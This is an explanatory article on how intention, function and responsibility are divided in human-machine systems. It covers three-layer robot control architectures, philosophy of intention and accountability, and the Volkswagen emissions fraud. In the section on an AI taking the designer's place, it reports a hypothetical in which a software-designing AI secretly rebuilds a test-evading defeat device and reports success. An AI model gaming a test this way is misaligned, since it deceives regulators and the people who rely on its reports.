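# Three-layer models of human-machine systems: how intention, function and responsibility are divided between people and machines

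## What is divided between people and machines

A human-machine system consists of people and machines that do a job together, such as a pilot with an autopilot, a doctor with a diagnostic program, or a person in a car that steers itself. Layered models split such a system into levels. Engineers mostly use them to organise control inside the machine, while philosophers and lawyers use them to sort out who wanted the job done, who did which part of it, and who is responsible when it goes badly.

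In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer, the system's designer, writes the driving software for a car. A fleet company, the deployer, buys the car, chooses the roads and hours it works, and rents it out by the trip. The user sits in the driver's seat, enters a destination, and must watch the road and take over when the software sounds a warning. The software steers, brakes and accelerates. One evening, on an unlit road, the software detects a cyclist late and sounds the warning two seconds before impact. The user does not brake in time, and the cyclist breaks a leg. The manufacturer had tested the software mostly in daylight, but the fleet company ran the car after dark anyway.

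The accident raises three separate questions: whose purpose the car was serving, who was performing which task, and who is responsible for the injury. The answers differ from party to party.

| Party | Purpose | Task | Answers for the injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (designer) | To sell cars that drive well | Writing and testing the software | Possibly, for thin testing at night |
| Fleet company (deployer) | To earn fares | Choosing roads and hours | Possibly, for running the car after dark |
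| Person in the seat (user) | To get home | Choosing the destination, watching, taking over | Possibly, for braking late |
| Software | Disputed; it follows goals that people set | Steering, braking, warning | No, under present law |

### Intention, function, agency and delegation

An intention is a commitment to a goal and to a plan for reaching it. The user intends to get home, and the fleet company intends to make money from the trip. Whether the software intends anything is disputed. Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) defines a goal as what the machine's mathematics encodes, and an intention as the human act of choosing and endorsing that goal. By these definitions, the software has goals (reach the address, stay in lane, hit nothing), but only people have intentions. Gräbe and Kleemann's *Intentionality and Machines* (2022) likewise traces any intention in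 a machine to the people who built it and those who use it.

Others set a lower bar for intention. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), much of the theory of intention applies to any rational agent that plans towards goals with limited resources, conscious or not, and AI systems therefore already show "functionally intentional behaviour". In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the AI a legal person. The disagreement is about whether an intention is simply a state that guides behaviour towards a goal, or also requires someone who adopted the goal and could give it up. It matters less for blame than one might expect, since Gervais and Nay also want human responsibility to stay where it is.

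A function is a task or capability that a person or a machine performs within the system. Steering the car is a function, and so is watching the road while the software steers. (The "objective function" of machine learning, a formula that scores a program's outputs during training, is something else.)

*Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks* (Engen, Pickering and Walland, 2016) compares two common definitions of agency. The one from sociology is "the capability to make a difference", and the one from psychology covers only intentional acts. The software that turned the wheel towards the cyclist had causal agency, in the sociological sense, while the user who set off for home had both causal and intentional agency.

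In the barest causal sense, even a pothole has agency, because it makes a difference to where a car goes. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, therefore require an agent to have some control over the situation. By this standard, a hammer and a wind-up toy are not agents, but an electric toy car programmed to steer by rules just qualifies. The driving software easily meets the standard, but that does not make it a candidate for blame. Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often call a system an agent without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

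Delegation is handing a task, and the authority to carry it out, to another person or to a machine. The user delegates the steering by pressing the start button. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, distinguishes this kind of "low-level" principal, who hands over the task at the time of use, from the "high-level" principals, who design, constrain and approve the machine for that task long before. The manufacturer's engineers are high-level principals, and the fleet company is partly both. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, defines delegated agency as agency that people authorise and constrain for specific purposes, and separates it from moral authority, the legitimate capacity to make decisions that carry normative weight. Permission to steer therefore does not include the authority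 to decide whose safety counts for more.

### Four senses of responsibility

"The user was responsible" can mean at least four things. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of these meanings.

Causal responsibility is an agent's contribution to producing an outcome. Porter and colleagues treat it as a threshold, and suggest a test from legal theory in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The late detection, the unlit road, the car's speed and the user's slow braking were together enough to injure the cyclist. If any one had been missing, the rest would not have been enough, so each counts as a cause. The test does not rank the causes, and it applies to software and darkness as well as to people.

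Role responsibility consists of the duties attached to a position. The car's user has a duty to watch and take over. Porter and colleagues argue that a machine can be given tasks but can't have moral or legal duties. They also argue that a fair role has a clear description that suits the context, a workload the person can manage, and no conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable role is taking over an automated vehicle instantaneously, and a user given a two-second warning is close to that situation.

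People are morally responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to praise them, blame them or demand answers from them for it. This responsibility has two grades. An outcome is *attributable* to people when it resulted from their voluntary conduct, so that others may reasonably ask for their reasons. People are *accountable* when they also failed in a duty or took less care than they owed. The manager who sent the car out after dark owes the cyclist an explanation, but deserves blame only if the explanation is poor.

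Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. If the cyclist sues the fleet company for negligence, a court will ask whether the company owed a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach caused the injury, and whether the injury fell within the duty's scope.

These senses depend on one another but are distinct. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, being a cause is necessary but never sufficient for liability and for moral attributability. Holding a legal duty is also necessary but not sufficient for liability. The law does not always fit this scheme, since it sometimes makes an employer pay for a wrong that only the employee committed. The scheme is still useful for avoiding the most common mistake, which is to stop looking after finding a cause or a person whose job it was.

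The software is not responsible in the moral or legal sense. Porter and colleagues exclude it because it cannot choose to act differently, while other philosophers cite its lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter's earlier thesis applies this exclusion to present machines but not to every possible machine.

### The control and knowledge conditions

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) starts from two conditions for fairly holding a person morally responsible, both of which go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Under the control condition, the action must originate with the agent, who acts voluntarily. Under the knowledge condition, the agent must know what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) instead lists a causal connection,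 knowledge and freedom to choose. Porter has four conditions: control, knowledge, a general capacity for responsible agency and some causal contribution. Most adults have the capacity, and nearly everyone connected with an accident contributed something to it, so the hard cases depend on control and knowledge.

Responsibility cannot require complete control, because nobody controls everything that an action depends on. Porter separates direct control, such as turning the wheel by hand, from indirect control, which works through a mechanism. Indirect control cannot by itself be an excuse, because then anyone who acted through a device would escape responsibility.

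The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also distinguish regulative control, which is the ability to do otherwise, from guidance control, which requires only that the action come from the agent's own reasoning in a way that responds to reasons. Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments show how someone could have guidance control without regulative control. In one, a man decides to shoot someone. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would force him to fire if he wavered, but he does not waver and the device stays idle. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, so regulative control cannot be necessary for responsibility, though it may be enough.

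In the last two seconds before the collision, the car's user arguably had neither kind of control, because there was too little time to avoid the cyclist and the steering did not come from the user's reasoning. Twenty minutes earlier, the user had both kinds of control over the decision to set off. The verdict depends on which moment one examines, so Coeckelbergh insists on asking who did what and when, going back through the development of the software. It also depends on whether people can exercise guidance control through a computer. Porter thinks they could, in which case the people involved earlier, such as the developers, could still be held responsible.

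Knowledge does not have to be perfect either. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A machine can make them harder to foresee, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes in the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation device that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One operator testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which were unrelated to patient safety. She tended to ignore them and failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

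In the example of the invented car, the manufacturer and the user each meet only one of the two conditions. The manufacturer knew how little testing it had done at night but could not brake the car that evening, while the user could brake but did not know about the testing. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when no one meets both conditions but it still seems that someone should be held responsible.

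### Two meanings of "layer"

In engineering, layers are usually levels of control, ordered by speed and abstraction. The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* describes the general pattern. Each layer receives commands from the layer above and percepts (processed sensor information) from the layer below, combines them with stored information, and sends commands down and more abstract percepts up. In a car, for example, the top level plans a half-hour route, the middle level chooses manoeuvres such as overtaking a bus, and the bottom level corrects the steering angle many times a second. Three-layer control architectures in robotics follow this pattern.

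In the other use, the layers are intention, function and responsibility, the things to be divided between people and machines. These layers have no speed, and no commands pass between them. One person can have a share of all three, as the car's user does.

*Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021), which deals with people physically coupled to machines, splits a task into decomposition, decision and action. It places both a human and a machine control mechanism at every level, so the levels alone do not show who is in control. In a car, for example, the user could choose the manoeuvre while the software carries it out, or the reverse.

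"Three-layer" therefore refers to a family of models, not a single standard theory. *Human-machine Symbiosis* cites three-level designs for automation from 1983 and 2001, and later models that add a fourth level where person and machine communicate about their cooperation. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* distinguishes operational, strategic and moral autonomy, each of which presupposes the one before it. Hilbert's five layers are stages in making and using an AI system. Some authors combine the two meanings. Tech Briefs' *Human-Robot Interaction*, for example, matches philosophers' levels of human intention to the three layers of a robot's control system.

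No established theory appears to use exactly the three layers of intention, function and responsibility. The nearest match is a self-published white paper by Velsanet (2025), which divides AI systems into intent, judgment and execution. Velsanet argues that a single intelligence performing all three would validate its own aims with no outside check, and that two layers would still lack an independent mediator, so at least three are needed. In this model, the intent and execution layers cannot do each other's work, and the layer with the most power has the least freedom. Each layer is responsible for its own part, which Velsanet claims makes evading responsibility "structurally impossible".

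The paper offers no implementation or test. In the car example, assigning every duty in advance might not settle who is responsible, because the manufacturer and the fleet company could still dispute whether poor software or a poor choice of road injured the cyclist. Velsanet also attaches responsibility to each layer, whereas the triple of intention, function and responsibility treats it as a separate thing to allocate.

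### Why the layers move separately

Suppose an overnight update transfers steering from a car's user to its software. The function has moved, but the purpose is still to take the user home, and if the traffic code still calls the person in that seat the driver, the legal role is also unchanged. The user does, however, have less influence on what happens. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes this as a mismatch between role responsibility and causal responsibility, which can arise even when designers reserve important functions for the human. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) points out that assigning someone a role does not specify how that person's actions affect the outcome.

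Intention and responsibility can shift without changing who does which task. If the fleet company retunes the car to favour punctuality over caution, its goals influence every trip more, but everyone keeps the same job. If a legislature makes manufacturers pay for all collisions, liability shifts to them without changing who steers. Even the handover of a single function has several parts. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, treat ability, authority, control and responsibility as distinct but connected. For example, the software may be in control of the car and able to overtake, but lack permission to do so.

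A machine can perform a function while a person bears the responsibility for it. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists the software developers, the car's maker, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator as parties who might bear responsibility. Only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent but object that she alone was held liable, although investigators had documented engineering failures and prosecutors never charged Uber's self-driving unit.

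## Planning, sequencing and control inside the machine

The phrase "three-layer architecture" comes from mobile robotics, where engineers needed slow reasoning and fast reactions to run in the same machine. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* traces the design to the shortcomings of two earlier ones.

### Sense-plan-act and subsumption

Until about 1985, most researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The sensing part turned sonar or camera data into a model of the world, the planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and the execution part carried out the plan. Information flowed only in that direction. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step went wrong, the robot continued with the later steps even though they no longer suited the situation. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because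 someone had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop button.

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, added the engineering objection that such a robot cannot run until every part exists, and that changing one part often means changing its neighbours. Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, divides control by behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and the one above makes it head for distant places that look reachable. The system has no central controller, and each layer is a network of simple programs that exchange messages. A higher layer can replace a message inside a lower one for a set time, but the lower layer otherwise keeps running as before.

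Brooks's robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours. With only the lowest layer switched on, it moved away from anything that approached, so two people could herd it through doorways. Later subsumption robots moved quickly but did little beyond navigating. The most capable, Herbert, fetched soda cans in an office, but according to Gat no record exists of it completing a whole retrieval flawlessly. Because higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, engineers could not design the layers separately. Subsumption also avoided stored information, which left robots dependent on unreliable sensors. A sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and never return, and a robot with no record of the wall may then drive into it.

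Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, avoided interference between its control layers by letting higher layers advise lower ones instead of overriding them. It collected styrofoam cups reliably, but giving it a different task meant rewriting its program.

### The controller, the sequencer and the deliberator

Around 1990, several groups arrived at a similar solution: a fast controller, a slow planner and a sequencer connecting them. James Firby's 1989 thesis contains the earliest description. Gat's version is called ATLANTIS. The best-known version, 3T, uses Firby's sequencer. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes several robots that ran on 3T. The table uses the ATLANTIS names for the layers and applies them to the example car.

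| Layer | What it computes | Stored information | Cycle time in 3T | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberator | Plans and other slow searches | Predictions about the future | Seconds to tens of seconds | A route home, and a new one if a road closes |
| Sequencer | Which behaviour to run next | Memory of the past | Tenths of a second | Switching from lane-following to overtaking, or to a takeover warning |
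| Controller | Motor commands from sensor readings | As little as possible | Milliseconds | Steering and braking |

The controller runs feedback loops, such as following a wall or moving to a point without hitting anything. Gat sets four constraints on it. Each pass through a loop must finish within a short, fixed time. Stored information should expire quickly so that errors in it cannot last, except in filters that smooth noisy readings. The output must vary continuously with whatever the controller stores, which leaves abrupt switches to the sequencer. Finally, the controller must "fail cognizantly", meaning that it must detect every failure to do its job, because Gat thinks algorithms that never fail are impossible on real robots.

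The sequencer chooses among these behaviours and sets their parameters. It can keep records, such as which doors the robot has already tried, but it must work quickly relative to the pace of change around the robot, which usually rules out searching through possible futures. In Firby's system, the sequencer draws on a library of Reactive Action Packages (RAPs), each of which describes one or more ways to do a task. In an example from Bonasso and colleagues, a robot has to dock with a spacecraft. If the hull is ferrous, the RAP's method is to approach and attach magnetically. If not, it is to approach and grip. Either way, the sequencer waits for the controller to signal that the robot has docked.

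The deliberator has no such limits. It runs as a separate process, and the robot may change behaviour several times before the deliberator produces an answer. In 3T the planner sends plans down to the sequencer, while in ATLANTIS the sequencer queries the deliberator as needed.

A simulated space-station repair robot shows how 3T handles failure. If an attachment point is broken, the robot detects the fault only when it tries to attach. The RAP then picks another point from a list, and the planner adjusts the schedule for the delay. If the new point also gives access to the next job, the planner deletes a move that is no longer necessary. When an arm fails, the RAP substitutes the other arm and the planner reassigns later tasks. After enough malfunctions, the planner abandons the plan and sends the robot back to its docking station.

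In the example car, a controller that met Gat's constraint on failure would have detected that its sensors were performing poorly in the dark and reported this well before the cyclist appeared. The sequencer could then have slowed the car or asked the user to take over. Instead, the first sign of trouble came two seconds before impact, too late for a deliberator that needs seconds to produce a plan. The only method the sequencer had left was to warn the user. That method assumes the user is always ready, like the repair robot's spare arm, but a user may not be.

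Alfred, a 1993 contest robot that Gat describes in detail, guarded against poor sensing by slowing immediately at any sign of an obstacle and speeding up again only after a series of clear readings.

### Why three layers?

Gat argues that the reason for having exactly three layers is stored internal state, the information a program keeps about the world. This information can become false without the program detecting it, which was the problem with sense-plan-act, but a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors. The three-layer design therefore assigns algorithms to layers by what they store. Those that store nothing go in the controller, those that store memories go in the sequencer, and those that store predictions go in the deliberator. The abstract of an earlier paper, *On the Role of Stored Internal State* (Gat, 1993), gives the underlying rule that stored information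 may guide a robot's actions, but immediate control still needs local sensor data.

The argument leaves out the present. Gat counts a model of the current world as stored state but assigns it to no layer, and concedes that the architecture largely ignores world modelling. Alfred does not fit the scheme exactly either. Its deliberator worked out the robot's position in a maze by comparing the turns it had made with a map. This task used memory of the past rather than prediction, but it belonged in the top layer because it required a search. Alfred's controller stored collisions for a few seconds so that the robot could back away. Gat says this response would ideally have been in the sequencer, but the strain on the motors had to be relieved at once. In both cases, speed mattered more than the kind of information stored. Bonasso and colleagues also start from cycle time when they allocate work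 to layers, then consider the amount of data involved, the tools each layer offers and how easily an operator must be able to change the routine.

Speed alone does not require three layers. Gat measures "fast" and "slow" relative to the environment. Gat accepts that if the planner were fast enough, or the environment changed slowly enough, the controller could contain the planner, which would make the design sense-plan-act again. Some tasks need no planner. Chip, a 3T robot at the University of Chicago, picked up hundreds of pieces of trash using only the lower two layers.

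Gat also says that at least three groups reached the design more or less independently. This is some evidence that it works, but Bonasso and colleagues, who include Gat, report that ATLANTIS and 3T grew out of the same work. The state argument is better at explaining why the division is useful than why it should have exactly three parts. Gat acknowledges this elsewhere in the chapter, describing the guidelines as empirical observations about robots and their environments.

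### Language models above learned controllers

In the 1990s, engineers wrote all three layers by hand. Many recent robots instead use a language model for planning and a trained neural network for movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which an "embodied reasoning" model, specialised for physical scenes, breaks a task into steps. This model passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements.

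Planning failures fell from 25.5% with a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 9% with this specialised planner. Failures to carry out a step fell from 13% to 9%, and failures to recognise when a step was finished fell from 6% to 4%. This comparison shows the value of such a reasoning model at the level of the whole system, which *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues is necessary.

The system keeps Gat's separation between planning and moment-to-moment control, but only partly meets the requirement of cognizant failure. It checks whether each step has succeeded, but the check is sometimes wrong, so the robot can move on from a step it has not completed.

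Helix 02, Figure AI's software for humanoid robots, has three learned layers. According to Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 2 reasons slowly about goals and sequences behaviours, System 1 sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and System 0 handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that, by the company's count, System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

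The fast layers fit Gat's demand for short, regular cycles, but the boundaries between layers have moved. System 2 combines the deliberator with the sequencer, and the old controller has become two layers. Choosing the next behaviour is now part of a slow process, which Gat's time limit on the sequencer was meant to prevent. The Decoder notes that there are no data on error rates or on how many attempts the demonstration took, so it is unknown whether Helix 02 detects its own failures reliably.

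Google has since updated both halves of its system. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a reasoning model that is better at using tools and coordinating several robots, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a more dexterous controller. There is still a practical reason to keep planning and control apart, even with a stronger language model. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, chose a robot's actions directly or worked with a pretrained controller, and precise and dynamic movement remained difficult.

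### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie has divided human intention in a similar way, and *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) sets out an updated version of the model. A distal intention is a commitment to a goal and a plan, such as driving home after work. It should be consistent with itself and with the person's beliefs and other plans. A proximal intention fits the plan to the current situation, such as leaving now, in this car, from this parking space. A motor intention specifies the movements, such as how to grip the door handle, and works mostly automatically and on a very short timescale.

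Earlier philosophers had distinguished intentions about the future from intentions about the present. Pacherie added the motor level partly to deal with cases like the following. John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but when he sees his beloved, he is so overcome that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention causes the movement, but he does not perform an action. According to the model, this is because the causal chain bypasses his motor intentions.

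The higher levels stay active while the person acts. For example, a driver's distal intention includes checking whether the trip is still worthwhile if it requires a long detour. The higher levels also leave much undecided. Someone who intends to pick up a cup has not yet settled the grip, the force or the angle of the hand, which depend on the cup's shape and position. The motor level can respond to a change before the person is aware of it. In a 1991 experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod, people reached for a target that suddenly moved. They corrected their reach without difficulty but did not notice the change until almost half a second after it happened.

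Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action*, compare these levels with a robot architecture and find "an interesting convergence". Both start with a plan, adapt it to the situation and end in fast, detailed control of movement. The levels don't match exactly, because the top level of the robot architecture contains a fast supervisor as well as a planner, and so includes some of what Gat gives to the sequencer. Gat also says that the way people follow instructions inspired this kind of sequencing, so the two traditions did not develop in complete isolation.

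The layers also communicate differently in machines and people. In 3T, a program can match the planner's tasks to RAPs by comparing their written effects, because engineers designed the two notations to fit together. People's plans consist of concepts, but their motor intentions have a different format, and philosophers disagree about how the plans guide the motor intentions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie favour motor schemas, which are stored outlines of familiar actions with settings such as distance and speed left open. Others propose that an intention points to a motor representation, as a person giving directions points to a line on a map. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that this does not explain how the intention comes to point to the right motor representation.

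### Stacking blocks with a robot

When a robot works with a person, its plan also has to fit the person's. Clodic and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined task in which a person and a robot, facing each other across a table, have to stack four blocks in a fixed order and then put a pyramid on top. Each can reach only some of the blocks and one of the two pyramids. They can place blocks, remove them, hand them over or steady the stack.

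Clodic and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty that can disrupt such a task. Motivational uncertainty is doubt about whether the other partner shares the goal or will keep sharing it, since the person might, for example, get bored halfway up the stack. Instrumental uncertainty arises when the partners share the goal but haven't settled how to reach it, such as who should place the pyramid. Common-ground uncertainty concerns what each partner knows about the other's knowledge. Both may have the same plan without knowing that they do, or the person may assume that the robot can see a block that is hidden from it.

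To cope with these, the robot needs a model of its partner as well as of itself. At the distal level, it represents the shared goal, its own part of the plan and the points where its part meets the person's. At the proximal level, it predicts what the person will do and adjusts. Suppose the person drops a block on the robot's side of the table. The robot could put the block back within the person's reach, which is a *dyadic* adjustment to the partner's action. Or it could place the block on the stack itself, which is a *triadic* adjustment to the shared goal. At the motor level, the robot and the person may be directly coupled, as when the robot passes the person a block and responds to the pull of their hand.

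The takeover in the example car is also a joint action, but it is badly coordinated because the user hears an alarm and may not know that there is a cyclist, or whether to brake or swerve. The car makes a dyadic adjustment when it hands over control and waits, whereas it would make a triadic adjustment if it braked while sounding the alarm.

Clodic and colleagues offer a framework but no experiment. Khamassi, Girard and colleagues (2016) give it some support in *Integration of Action, Joint Action and Learning in Robot Cognitive Architectures*. They reviewed experiments with robots and found that partly similar mechanisms can coordinate the levels of action whether a robot works alone or with a person.

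### Does a robot with a plan intend anything?

A robot's plan serves many of the same functions as a distal intention. One 3T robot navigated the corridors of an office building. When something blocked its way, it planned another route and checked whether that route would meet its deadlines. If the detour would take too long, it gave up the goal and went back to report failure. A person who intended to reach the elevator would do much the same.

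A distal intention, however, also settles which goal to pursue. In the main example that Bonasso and colleagues use to explain 3T, a human supervisor assigns the inspections and repairs, and the planner works out how to get them done. Even if the planner chose its own goals, people could still dispute whether the robot had an intention. *The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) starts from the causal theory of action, which holds that behaviour counts as action only if an appropriate mental event causes it. Asking whether a plan stored in a computer can be a mental event restates the original dispute over machine intention. Those who define intention by its function can say that the robot has an intention, while Hilbert, who reserves intention for the human act of endorsing a goal, can accept every detail of the architecture and still deny that it does.

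The lower layers are even weaker evidence that a machine has intentions. The philosopher Chiara Brozzo objects that human motor intentions are not genuine intentions, because people cannot consciously access them or integrate them with their beliefs and desires. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the levels above keep motor intentions consistent with the person's aims. That defence applies to a robot's controller only if the robot's planner already has intentions.

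The architecture also does not determine who is responsible for a failure, though it can help engineers find the faulty component, as the breakdown of failures in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* does. The car's logs might show that the controller detected the cyclist late and that the sequencer then issued the warning correctly, but they would not show whether the manufacturer should have tested more at night or whether the fleet company should have kept the car off that road.

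Clodic and colleagues come closer to the question when they discuss joint commitment. In the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, people who act together owe it to each other to do their parts. Clodic and colleagues ask how a robot could express such a commitment, keep track of it and end it, but leave the answers open. If machines cannot have duties, as Porter and colleagues argue, then only the people who built the car or put it on the road can owe its user anything during a takeover.

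## Agency shared by users, designers and artefacts

A description of a robot's control layers explains how the robot turns a goal into movement, but leaves out the people who chose the goal and built the robot. Several philosophers and sociologists include those people by treating what happens when someone uses a machine as the joint work of people and artefacts (human-made objects, including software). They agree that artefacts affect what happens, but disagree about whether this makes an artefact an agent and whether it changes anyone's responsibility.

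### Johnson's triad of intentionality

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that computers belong to the moral world but are not moral agents. She uses a standard account of action with five conditions. The agent must have an internal mental state, which includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". The agent must also do something outwardly, the mental state must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can benefit or suffer from it. A computer can meet every condition except the first. For example, a change inside a computer can cause a signal that turns off a patient's life support.

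Johnson emphasises the intending to act most. Suppose John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun at hand. John shoots and Jack does not, a difference Johnson attributes to John's free choice. Some researchers reply that neural networks are also non-deterministic, and so may be free in some sense. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether this non-determinism resembles human freedom in the morally relevant way. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt that computers are moral agents, but it does not establish Johnson's stronger conclusion that they never can be.

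Computers have what Johnson calls intentionality, a built-in readiness to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine, for example, was designed to respond to typed words with a list of results, whereas nobody designed a stick to move when pushed. The system's readiness comes from its designer's intentions and stays latent until a user's intentions activate it. Every use of a computer therefore combines the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user.

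Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson then considers a program that plants malicious code in vulnerable computers and learns from each attempt which technique works best. In time, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, and people who release something they do not fully understand are taking a risk. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer of the example car would still have a share in what the car did, even if no engineer could reconstruct why it detected the cyclist late.

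### Triadic agency and the Volkswagen fraud

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, develop the triad into a method for tracing responsibility. They no longer credit artefacts with intentionality, except as a metaphor. In what they call triadic agency, the causal agency of artefacts combines with the intentional agency of people:

1. A user wants to achieve a goal and delegates the task to a designer.
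2. The designer accepts the task and creates an artefact to achieve the goal.
3. The artefact supplies the causal efficacy, meaning that it produces the effects the goal requires.

Their main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect emissions tests. During a test, the software adjusted valves and catalytic converters to reduce emissions. In ordinary driving it turned this equipment off, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

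The "user" in this triad is Volkswagen's top management, which wanted a car that performed well and passed the test. The engineers are the designers, and the defeat device is the artefact. Johnson and Verdicchio call the managers "commissioning users" to distinguish them from end users such as the cars' drivers, who are not part of the triad.

According to management, the engineers realised that the engines could not meet the standard without a significant investment, did not want to bring their superiors bad news, and added the device on their own. If so, the engineers intended to break the law and the managers perhaps did not. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that the managers had still intentionally set both goals and created a culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure. The software was essential to the fraud, but as far as Johnson and Verdicchio knew, nobody suggested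 that it was responsible. Yet the possibility of such a device helped to shape what the engineers intended, so the software did more than carry out a finished plan. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore think that listing the human and technical contributions separately would leave out part of what happened.

In the example car, the manufacturer's managers, its engineers and the driving software form a triad of this kind. The person in the driver's seat is not part of it, but is the user in Johnson's earlier triad, where using a system means giving it input. Analysing the cyclist's injury requires both triads. Even then, the fleet company fits only partly, because it put the car into service but did not order its development.

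### When an AI takes the designer's place

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an AI that designs software. Management tells it to get the car through the EPA test without making the car more expensive, and the AI reports that it has succeeded. The EPA later discovers that the AI has written essentially the same defeat device. The scenario was futuristic in 2018, but AI models now routinely write software.

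Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the managers, the AI and the device jointly produce the fraud. The AI has only causal agency, so it cannot be malicious or negligent. Only the managers have intentions, but Johnson and Verdicchio do not conclude that they are wholly to blame. They go back to an earlier triad, in which the managers commissioned human software engineers to build the AI. The managers may have asked for a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. Alternatively, the engineers may have ignored a request for a law-abiding system, or negligently failed to ask whether the system would have to meet legal requirements. Different people would be to blame in each scenario, and Johnson and Verdicchio deliberately do not say which one occurred.

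The triad only partly applies when an AI replaces the engineers. Its second step requires a designer who accepts a task and intends to complete it, which an AI without intentions cannot do. The AI is closer to a second artefact that makes the first one. The wrong may also be different. By management's account of the actual case, the engineers meant to deceive the EPA. In the AI version, it is possible that nobody meant to, and then anyone involved could be guilty of carelessness at most.

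Johnson and Verdicchio's most extreme case is a superintelligence that sets its own goals, designs the solutions and carries them out, so that it acts as user, designer and artefact at once. They leave open whether a machine could have intentions, because they know of no decisive evidence either way. They argue that some people must still have built such a system and delegated goals to it, and that investigators should trace the chain back to those people. They concede that this would be "difficult (but not impossible)" with a long chain, and that the only fault investigators found might be negligence. Tracing the chain back will always lead to people, but they may not be at fault, since negligence depends on what they could reasonably have foreseen.

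The categories of user, designer and artefact are also too few for systems that learn from data. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system causes harm: the system, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the software engineers, the developers of the underlying algorithms, and the people who supply the training data, often unknowingly. Noller (2024) observes in *Extended human agency* that anyone who publishes text on the internet may be contributing to an AI's training data, and that such data carry human purposes. Someone whose blog post ends up in a training set has not commissioned or designed the system.

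### Delegation and scripts

The main rivals to the triad predate the Volkswagen scandal but can be applied to it. The sociologist Bruno Latour gives artefacts a much larger role. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), he describes trying to drive without a seat belt. The car flashed a light and sounded an alarm, and after twenty seconds he gave in and buckled up. He attributes this good behaviour to the driver, the car, the engineers and the police together.

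Latour suggests measuring how much work people delegate to an artefact by imagining what they would have to do without it. Without hinges, for example, visitors would have to break through a wall and rebuild it behind them. An automatic door-closer does the work of a porter. It also imposes behaviour on people, which Latour calls prescription. If the spring is too strong, they have to hurry through or get hit in the face.

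Madeleine Akrich uses the related term "script" for the expectations about users that designers build into an object. According to *Notes on "The De-scription of Technical Objects"*, a summary of the chapter in which Akrich introduces the term, designers imagine people with particular tastes, skills and motives, and build the object for them. In the example car, the script is that the driver can watch an empty road for an hour and then react to a cyclist within two seconds. If few people can do that, the script is faulty, and the driver's slow braking looks less like a personal failing.

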